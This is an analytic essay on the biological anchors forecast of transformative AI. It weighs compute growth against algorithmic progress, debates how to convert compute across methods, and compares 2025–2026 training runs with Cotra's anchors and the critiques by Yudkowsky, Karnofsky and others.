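Suppose two companies reach the same score in the same month, one with 10^26 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^25. A year later, a third company reaches it with 10^25 FLOP. The efficiency gain is tenfold measured from the first company and twofold measured from the second. Shah recommends giving two figures, one for catching up with Grok or Llama (Meta's models) and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Only the second figure is a reasonable measure of how fast the best methods improve, and even that can be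 too high if the later company used distillation.

Measuring progress also requires choosing a score. Prediction error is convenient because it falls smoothly, but its connection to useful abilities is less certain. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) pointed out that the evidence linking it to human judgements of a model's language came from two experiments with only 8 and 24 data points. Tests of practical skills are closer to what forecasters care about, but each test covers only a few years of progress because a model that scores nearly 100% has little room left to improve.

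### The case for counting compute

A quantity can grow steadily for decades and still be irrelevant to the goal. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who predicts space travel from the length of ships. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. Alexander's rough figure for the Moon is 350,000 metres, which is 1,750 times longer and would take about 10.8 doublings. At 18 years per doubling, ships would reach that length in 2052. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast fails because making ships longer doesn't help anyone build a rocket.

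Yudkowsky thinks forecasts from operation counts fail in the same way that a forecast from the brain's 20 watts would. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast from power use seriously if it met several conditions, which he thinks forecasts from computation do meet. Researchers would need a way to exclude gratuitously wasted power. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more of the remaining power, and show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use. Machines would have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain in power use, and starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech. Finally, no better measure could be available.

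Computation meets the first condition least well, because nobody has a good way to remove the waste from a brain's operation count. The evidence for systematic improvement is much better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that progress since 2020 has come from building giant data centres. According to the Epoch AI figures it cites, physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 54% of the combined growth and algorithms for 46%.

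Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the evolution estimate, had made a stronger claim for compute in the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He described AI progress as the product of compute, research labour and time. Over the history of the field, compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. He therefore thought that hardware growth explained more of the progress than labour growth did, and that forecasters should pay most attention to hardware.

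Some of what looks like algorithmic progress also depends on hardware. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments, tune the part of a chess program that scores positions, and use methods that are useless on a small machine. If part of the threefold yearly algorithmic gain that Epoch AI estimates exists only because of larger computers, compute accounts for more than 54% of the progress.

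The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant amount of labour doesn't mean constant algorithms. Labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so they can improve enormously while the team stays the same size. This is a good objection to any argument based only on how much each input grew. Shulman agreed that totals can't separate the effects of two inputs that always rise together. He pointed to evidence that could, such as tests of old and new software on old and new hardware, and periods when hardware trends suddenly changed. He thought most of it favoured hardware, although software also contributed.

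There may be no precise way to split the gains between design and hardware. If a new design works only on a large machine, removing either one removes the whole gain, so either could be given all the credit. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, accepted that hardware is informative in general, but said that better software might still change the amount of hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that such advances would be much harder to predict than cheaper chips.

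Shulman's list doesn't include data. In the discussion under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, the commenter who questioned prediction error also thought that a lack of suitable training data might hold AI back more than a lack of compute. The opposing argument was that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to create and select training material. This argument seems right for tasks that people know how to demonstrate, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody knows how to test, since the professionals wouldn't know what to produce.

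### Chess programs in 1995 and 2015

Chess allows one of the tests Shulman had in mind, because an old program still runs on a new computer. Using measurements by a researcher named Hippke, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, which came out about twenty years later. Christiano avoided the later versions of Stockfish that score positions with a trained neural network, because he wanted to compare only the compute that programs use while playing.

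According to *Biological Anchors*, Christiano found that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have let a team win for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. Over twenty years, this means that software halved the compute needed every three and a half years, while the cost of hardware halved at least every two years. Christiano concluded that software had mattered several times less than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

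He then reversed the comparison by asking what it takes to play as well as a 2015 program. Software looks far more important by this measure, because a 1995 program can't play that well on any realistic amount of hardware. The method therefore gives a gain of 50 at 1995 strength but no useful figure at 2015 strength.

Steiner suggested a simple formula for why this happens. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. From Hippke's graphs, he judged that a fixed program's rating rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute. Under that rule, going from 10^3 to 10^6 units of compute raises the rating as much as going from 10^6 to 10^12, and the next equal rise takes 10^24 units. Leaving out all constants, he wrote

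rating = log(log C) + t

where C is compute and t is time, which stands for steady improvement in software. If compute grows exponentially, log C is also proportional to t, and the rating improves at a rate of

1/t + 1

The 1/t term comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more until t is 1, when the two are equal, and by the time t is 10 software contributes ten times as much. Steiner fitted the formula by eye and warned that other problems may behave differently, so the formula only illustrates how the balance can change.

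The formula also treats software as equally helpful on any machine, which isn't quite true. Steiner noted that modern Stockfish beats older programs with the same resources, except on early computers with too little memory to load it. Shulman took the poor performance of new algorithms on old machines as evidence that much software work is adapting to better hardware.

The comparison at 2015 strength is more relevant to a forecast of transformative AI, because the forecast concerns abilities that existing methods have not reached. The amount of compute saved on a task that old methods could already do may be a poor guide to how much they would need for a harder one.

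### The range in which more compute helps

The chess result raises a problem for effective compute in general. Kosoy asked Shulman whether alpha-beta pruning could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. She also asked whether support vector machines, a classification method from before deep learning, could match the best image-recognition networks this way. Her last example was Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts and that no amount of hardware would turn into GPT-3.

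The researcher Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and that the returns fall steeply above this range. Old algorithms have small ranges, and within them a new algorithm may not be much better. He guessed that, at a small scale, replacing alpha-beta pruning with AlphaGo's method might help no more than a tenfold increase in compute, though he said he had no idea whether this was true. New algorithms get more performance from the same compute, but their main contribution is a wider range. To support his view, Xu cited published curves for transformers, the 2017 design behind the GPT models, and for LSTMs, an older type of language network.

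Xu gives most of the credit to compute. This choice is defensible but partly a matter of convention, since someone could use the same facts to credit the new algorithms, without which the extra chips would have achieved very little.

Suppose method A scores 40 points with 10^20 FLOP but can never score more than 60. Method B scores 40 with 10^19 FLOP and 70 with 10^22. Method B needs a tenth as much compute to score 40, so its efficiency gain at that score is 10. The usual conversion multiplies compute by this gain, which makes B's run of 10^22 FLOP equivalent to 10^23 FLOP of method A. But method A can't score 70 with any amount of compute.

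Kosoy questioned Xu's assumption that a FLOP in some later year converts into a fairly predictable number of 2020 FLOP. She argued that if the methods of 2020 reach steep diminishing returns, matching a later method with them might take an astronomical amount of compute, or be impossible. One could extend the 2020 curve as if it never flattened, but that would require a single scale of ability for both modern AI and people, like an Elo rating for real life, and she doubted that one existed. She also found it suspicious that performance should follow one smooth curve across very different algorithms.

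Chaining the comparisons avoids part of this difficulty. If a third method, C, scores 70 with a tenth of the compute that B needs, it has a gain of 10 over B, and multiplying the two gains gives a gain of 100 over A. Economists build long-run price indices in a similar way, by linking years whose goods overlap. The combined gain is a usable measure of how much methods have improved, but A might not match C even with 100 times the compute, and the figure would be different if the comparisons used other scores.

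Xu's account supports Cotra's neural network anchors only if 2020 methods extend to networks the size of a brain. Kosoy saw no reason to assume they do. Kokotajlo thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with the ideas of 2020. If he is right, the requirement has a definite meaning, but if he is wrong, no price trend can be used to convert the number of 2020 FLOP into a date.

### Yudkowsky's backtest

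Yudkowsky made a related argument with his example of the 2006 Go program, which runs Cotra's assumed rate backwards. He did the same with GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. If the rate held, researchers using only 2017 methods, without transformers, should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. More generally, pre-deep-learning methods from 2006 should be able to reproduce any 2021 result with about 50 times the compute. He considered these implications absurd.

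Xu's argument counts more clearly against the slow rate than against using a rate at all. At Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain, using methods two years older would require 9 times as much compute, which is much less surprising for GPT-2. From 2006 to 2021, the factor would be about 14 million. A faster rate doesn't answer the Go example as easily. If the methods of 2006 had already reached the top of their range, then by his reasoning no moderate multiple of AlphaGo's compute would have been enough, just as a faster machine can't make Fritz play as well as Stockfish.

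In the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Cotra replied that her definition allows a few years of research. She thought that, given that time, a good team could have matched GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

Her answer removes the contradiction but makes the backtest almost impossible to carry out, because the backtest now concerns what a past team would have invented.

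Kokotajlo suggested that the average rate combines slow ordinary progress with occasional breakthroughs. For example, if efficiency rises by 20% a year for nine years and then a new design improves it a hundredfold in the tenth, it rises about 516-fold in total. That is an average factor of 1.87 a year, although no single year was close to it. A smooth rate can be accurate over a decade and still be badly wrong for the two years on either side of the transformer's introduction. The timing of a forecast then depends on when the next breakthrough happens, and the past average is of very little use for predicting that.

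### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Raw totals of training compute can be misleading, as two recent OpenAI models show. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Epoch AI's estimates as about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. These figures are second-hand, taken from a summary written by the AI model Claude. If they are correct, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used at most half as much training compute as GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet was more capable. Earlier models in the series had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

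Adjusting for average algorithmic progress still leaves GPT-4.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5 in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the methods available for GPT-4.5 were about 8 times as efficient as GPT-4's, and those for GPT-5 about 14 times. GPT-4.5's training was then equivalent to at least 8 × 10^26 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, and GPT-5's to about 7 × 10^26. Working out GPT-5's effective compute from its scores would rank it higher by definition, but that figure couldn't then be used to predict the scores.

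This is largely because OpenAI moved compute to stages other than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the essay's summary, reinforcement learning typically took 1–10% as much compute as pre-training in early 2025, and OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1.

Increasing reinforcement learning compute can greatly improve a model's ability while hardly changing its total training compute. If pre-training takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1% as much, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by ten raises the total by 9%. In OpenAI's published results for o1 and o3 on AIME, a mathematics competition, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Performance still rose with the number of operations, but a forecaster who looked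 only at the overall total would have seen almost no change.

This can't go on indefinitely. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes total compute 5.5 times larger. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the gains were quick partly because reinforcement learning for language models started from almost nothing. The commenter considers reinforcement learning 1,000 to a million times less efficient than pre-training. The range is very wide, but if even the low end is right, further progress from this source should soon require much more compute.

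Developers have also moved compute to inference, which means running a finished model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, which takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 10^14 FLOP, and one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP. The training total doesn't include this inference compute. If training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, inference would match it after about 12.5 billion of the long answers.

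Hippke's chess comparison, by contrast, counts the operations a program performs while choosing its moves and leaves out those used to develop it. Either count can be a fair measure when the other stays fixed, but comparing an ordinary language model with a reasoning model requires both.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning at the time of use is the kind of change Yudkowsky warned about, because it altered the relation between compute and ability that Cotra's forecast depended on. Alexander sees a visible bend in the trend in 2024, but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. The commenter partly agrees with both, saying that longer reasoning provided about two years of progress at almost no cost. But its cost per answer soon exceeds that of hiring a person, the commenter argues, so it can't replace larger training runs for most tasks.

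## Whether counts from biology can bound the answer

Removing waste from a biological count is useful only if the corrected count has bearing on AI. Yudkowsky thinks it has almost none. Karnofsky and others think biology can at least suggest how much compute would be enough. The years since 2020 partly test both views.

### The 20-watt argument

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects mainly by comparing computation with energy use. If matching the brain's operations were a good reason to expect human-level AI, matching its 20 watts would be too, and computers were already using that much power decades ago.

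He argues that people reject the energy version only because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. Nobody knows how a brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will, and not knowing is no reason to expect the two to match. He adds that anyone who learned the details would find enormous differences and drop the comparison, so people may as well discount it now.

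Chips that are a thousand times more efficient can perform a thousand times as many operations on 20 watts, but a given program still needs the same number of operations. A forecaster who starts from energy therefore has to know how many operations a joule supports and what an algorithm can achieve with them, while one who starts from computation only has to know what the algorithm can achieve. For example, at 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, 20 watts supports 10^11 FLOP/s. That is a ten-thousandth of Cotra's central estimate for the brain, so the energy forecast is off by four orders of magnitude, even before accounting for uncertainty about the algorithm.

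Some tasks also require a minimum number of operations, such as the 2,449 evaluations for the game tree, so too little computation can make an ability impossible. But for the abilities that matter to a forecast, the proven minimums are far too low to help. Nobody knows how much an undiscovered method will achieve with each operation, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the algorithm.

Counting only the useful operations doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a forecast used energy instead, and neuroscientists found that only 5 of the brain's 20 watts support thought. Predicting human-level AI when computers can draw 5 watts would be no better than predicting it at 20, because the forecast would still lack a conversion from a brain's watts to a machine's. For computation, the missing conversion is the engineering overhead, the number of operations engineers need for each useful one in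 the brain.

### Estimating the conversion

One commenter on the dialogue agreed that the efficiency of AI relative to the brain is unknown and changes over time, but called it "another quantity we can have a distribution over". The commenter suggested looking at how much compute AI systems have needed to match people at various tasks, and how much this varies by task and year.

Whether this makes the biological count useful depends on how uncertain the conversion is. Suppose the brain's speed is uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude and the conversion by 2. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by 2.5 orders, and knowing the brain's speed exactly would reduce this to 2. If the conversion is uncertain by 8 orders, knowing the brain's speed would reduce the total only from 8.1 to 8, which hardly justifies doing the neuroscience.

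Cotra's estimate of the conversion had little to do with AI. She judged human designs to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip with that of a brain. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but Cotra's model treats the result as a requirement for 2020 and lowers it every year after that. If requirements halve every two and a half years, dating the same estimate to 2000 would make the 2020 requirement 256 times lower.

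The same weakness came up in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in which Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had reached its long timelines by invalid reasoning and had let them control its funding. Shah defended the anchors as the "worst form of timelines prediction except all the other approaches", though he agreed that the argument was crazy in some absolute sense. He worried about the assumption that, at any given time, the gap between natural and artificial things is about the same in different fields. He thought the evidence for this was very thin, and wanted more comparisons and a repeat of the analysis for years such as 1950 and 2000.

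He was right to ask for other years, because even if the gaps were equal in 2020, they couldn't have stayed equal for long. If machine learning becomes three times more efficient every year, it improves by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade, and dialysis machines have not improved nearly that much.

### An upper bound instead of a best guess

Karnofsky doesn't need the conversion to be accurate, because he uses the anchors as a soft upper bound. The compute requirement in any year is the amount needed by the most efficient method that works. If the medium-horizon anchor's method would work with 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the requirement can't be higher than that, and a more efficient method can only lower it. Waste doesn't undermine this bound, because repeating all of a process's operations is enough to get the result even if 99.9% of them achieve nothing.

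In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with many of the critics' complaints. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, and he expects that training data and environments, as well as compute, could hold it back. But he argues that by 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers will be "swimming in compute" and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He gives transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. His "mild surprise" if it hadn't arrived by 2060 would normally translate to a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered the estimate to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof.

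Cotra had made a similar argument. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her as saying that once a project can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody may well take that route or a cheaper one. She still presented her results as a central estimate, because other simplifications pushed the dates the opposite way. She expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI for years as early as 2025, since data and safety testing might not be ready, and to underestimate it for years as late as 2075, since researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

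Yudkowsky replies that a bound is worthless if the method behind it doesn't work at any scale. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain in 2008, but his forecast of human-level AI failed because nobody knew a program that could use the computation. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He called the assumption that it would work "not only tentative but probably false". Karnofsky thought a slightly modified claim was "tentative and probably true", namely that something not too far from GPT would be a strong contender, given decades of further innovation.

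Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, so the limit wasn't as close as Yudkowsky suspected. This improvement doesn't test his claim directly, because developers also changed their methods, notably by adding reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, and because no one has come near the amount of compute in question.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent in the dialogue also raises a good objection, that Yudkowsky can't call the forecast predictably too late while denying that it is an upper bound. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" to this, but separates the two claims: very little can be learned from the biological estimate, and his own view of AI happens to imply earlier dates. These claims are compatible. If the anchor's method fails at every scale but a different method needs only 10^28 FLOP, then the estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is far too high, and the argument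 that it would be enough is still wrong.

Karnofsky also doubts that the early systems will use much less compute than the brain. He understood Yudkowsky to expect software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and said he wouldn't bet on that happening in the coming decades, whatever is possible in principle. Cotra's model runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A system 100 times as efficient as the brain would run at 10^13, a thousand times less than Cotra's model. That reduction would cut the medium-horizon training requirement by a factor of about 250,000, so anyone who shares Karnofsky's doubt should be equally doubtful about such a large discount for waste.

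Language models provide some evidence on the other side. People read at roughly five tokens a second. At that pace, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the brain. But a brain also sees, controls a body and keeps learning while it reads. The comparison therefore shows that some language tasks need far less computation than a whole brain performs, but not that a whole mind would.

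### Between evolution and one brain

Near the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky suggests a less bad method for people who insist on using biology. He has them imagine two anchors, the computation needed to evolve brains and the computation needed to run one brain, with the requirement moving from the first towards the second as knowledge grows. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to produce intelligence than a vast evolutionary contest between programs, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. By his account, gradient descent has since reduced the requirement by ten orders of magnitude.

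A brain's computation is measured as a rate, so comparing it with 10^43 operations requires a length of time. The lifetime anchor's raw count of 10^24 FLOP is 19 orders of magnitude below 10^43, and gradient descent has covered just over half of that distance. In Cotra's figures, the lifetime anchor is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, and the medium-horizon anchor is 6.5 orders below the evolution anchor, or about 38% of the way down.

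In this picture, researchers avoid waste by learning which operations they can skip. The researchers of 1960 couldn't tell, so they would have had to repeat evolution's useless operations. A neuroscientist's estimate of the waste would not have helped them unless it came with a better method.

Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already works this way. That is partly true, because the framework includes both ends of the range and lowers every requirement as algorithms improve, but it keeps the anchors' weights fixed. If knowledge moves the requirement from the amount of computation evolution used towards the amount one brain uses in a lifetime, weight should shift over the decades from the evolution anchor towards the lifetime anchor.

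Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could predict a date from the picture, because nobody could graph how fast the relevant knowledge grows and some researchers might already know methods they hadn't published. He also didn't treat the computation one brain performs as a minimum. To think about how far progress could go, he imagined a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995.

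### A forecast without the anchors

Kokotajlo defends Cotra's framework, but he told Adam Shimi, a researcher who took Yudkowsky's side in the discussion, that he replaces her six anchors with his own probability distribution for the compute needed with 2020 methods. The anchors are among several considerations that influence his distribution. He keeps the rest of the model, which compares the compute needed with what a project can afford.

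Shimi replied that dropping the anchors doesn't answer the general objection, because Kokotajlo still needs evidence about how much compute is enough. Kokotajlo's evidence is mostly his list of things people might build with a trillion times more compute. A reader can check this list item by item, which is harder with an analogy to kidneys. But judging whether an untested design would be transformative still depends largely on intuition.

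Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra's model does, but derives the compute requirement from the scaling laws of language models. Waste in the brain or in evolution does not directly affect forecasts like these, because they do not count biological operations.

### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander considers the forecast's date of about 2050 no longer plausible and cites current views that range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander compares each of the forecast's inputs with later data, drawing on Crox's work.

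| Part of the forecast | Cotra's assumption | Finding in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3 times a year | 3 times a year |
| Spending on training runs | Rapid growth | Fairly close |
| Price of compute | Steady decline | Fairly close |
| Length of training runs | Left out | A further source of growth |
| Effective compute in total | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

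The expected total depends on the years it covers. Cotra's assumptions for 2025 to 2040 imply only 2.3 to 2.6 times a year.

Over five years, the difference between annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 230. Of that, algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 65, and spending, prices and longer runs together contribute about 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the error.

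A thousandfold discount for waste in biology would have moved the medium-horizon anchor's date from about 2046 to about 2030. Crox also gets 2030, without any such discount, when he puts Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. The date alone therefore can't show which correction is right. The case for blaming the growth assumptions is that people have measured growth, whereas nobody has measured the waste.

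Alexander also thinks Cotra's three horizon lengths were wrong. He cites a guess from the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI will start to improve itself seriously once it can complete tasks that take people weeks or months. If the effective horizon were a month instead of 8.8 hours, training would need about 83 times as much compute, which would delay the date by less than two years at recent growth rates. But task length differs from the horizon in Cotra's formula, since a model might learn to do a month's work from much shorter examples.

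The review gives two critics some credit. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He mainly meant the continued fall in the price of compute, but also pointed out how little evidence she had for algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn had warned that the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

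Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is more mixed. Yudkowsky expected the forecast to be too late because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Alexander calls this reasoning "basically on the mark", but says that the new paradigm hasn't appeared and that deep learning's quick success brought the dates forward. Yudkowsky calls his 2021 critique clearly correct in retrospect. The critique was right about the direction of the error, as far as anyone can judge from newer forecasts. But the known mistakes are in growth rates, and they don't show that biology was the wrong place to look for a compute requirement.

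### Whether the counts determined the date

Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's date came from psychology. He cited Charles Platt's generalisation that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did in 2020. If the wish for a reasonable-sounding date had guided her choices, a better figure for algorithmic progress would only have led her to adjust something else.

The evidence for this is weak. She found only two sources that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, said it was the part she had studied least, and invited readers to change her assumption. Commenters on the dialogue examined a set of past forecasts and found that the median since 1994 was roughly 35 years ahead, but Karnofsky didn't think the data followed Platt's rule closely. He also noted that his own median was 40 years away, while some people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or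 less. That spread counts against the idea that forecasters habitually place the date thirty years away, though it also suggests that the biological counts do little to narrow the date.

Forecasters who didn't use the anchors weren't obviously better. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Cotra's report predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Another commenter questioned whether Cotra's dates had held up worse than Yudkowsky's, since in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than giving wrong numbers. That is reasonable advice about beliefs, but a foundation must decide each year what to fund, and its decisions imply some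 view of the date.

### Training runs against the anchors

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The anchors describe requirements for 2020 methods, so a fair comparison must include five years of algorithmic progress. If efficiency tripled each year, methods became about 243 times as efficient, and the run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

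| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Median ÷ largest run | Median ÷ largest run in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million | 25,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^11 |

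The conversion to 2020 terms is uncertain because it assumes that 2020 methods would keep improving with that much compute, and that the run used methods of average efficiency. The largest runs may not have used such methods. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Shah gave Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B as likely exceptions.

Training runs have probably grown since. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If training runs grew at the same rate, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, but developers may not have used all of a large data centre for one run.

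If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the remaining factor of 250,000 for the medium-horizon anchor would take a little over five years from September 2025, or until around the end of 2030. This is close to Crox's result.

By 2026, AI systems could do a good deal of skilled work. Alexander's review cites METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, as finding that systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. In May, METR estimated that the tasks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time take people at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure.

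People disagree about whether such systems are transformative. Some consider language models generally intelligent, because a single model can write code and poetry and describe pictures. Others reply that the models do best on problems with thousands of published solutions and struggle with a company's old private code. Cotra defines transformative software as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable, but this definition doesn't easily settle the dispute. Growth is nowhere near that fast, but businesses take years to adopt new software, so current growth is weak evidence about what the software could do.

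With a waste factor of 1,000 and no extra engineering overhead, the medium-horizon median falls to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which the largest run of 2025 had already reached. If that discount were correct, the run would have had about an even chance of being large enough for transformative AI. Without the discount, the chance would have been about 4%, assuming the distribution has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

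Someone who thought the two cases equally likely and concludes that the run did not produce transformative AI should therefore lower the probability of the discounted case from 50% to about 34%. This modest change would be even smaller if the developers had enough compute but lacked suitable training data. A larger run that also fell short would be stronger evidence, either that the brain wastes less than this or that engineers can't yet avoid the waste.
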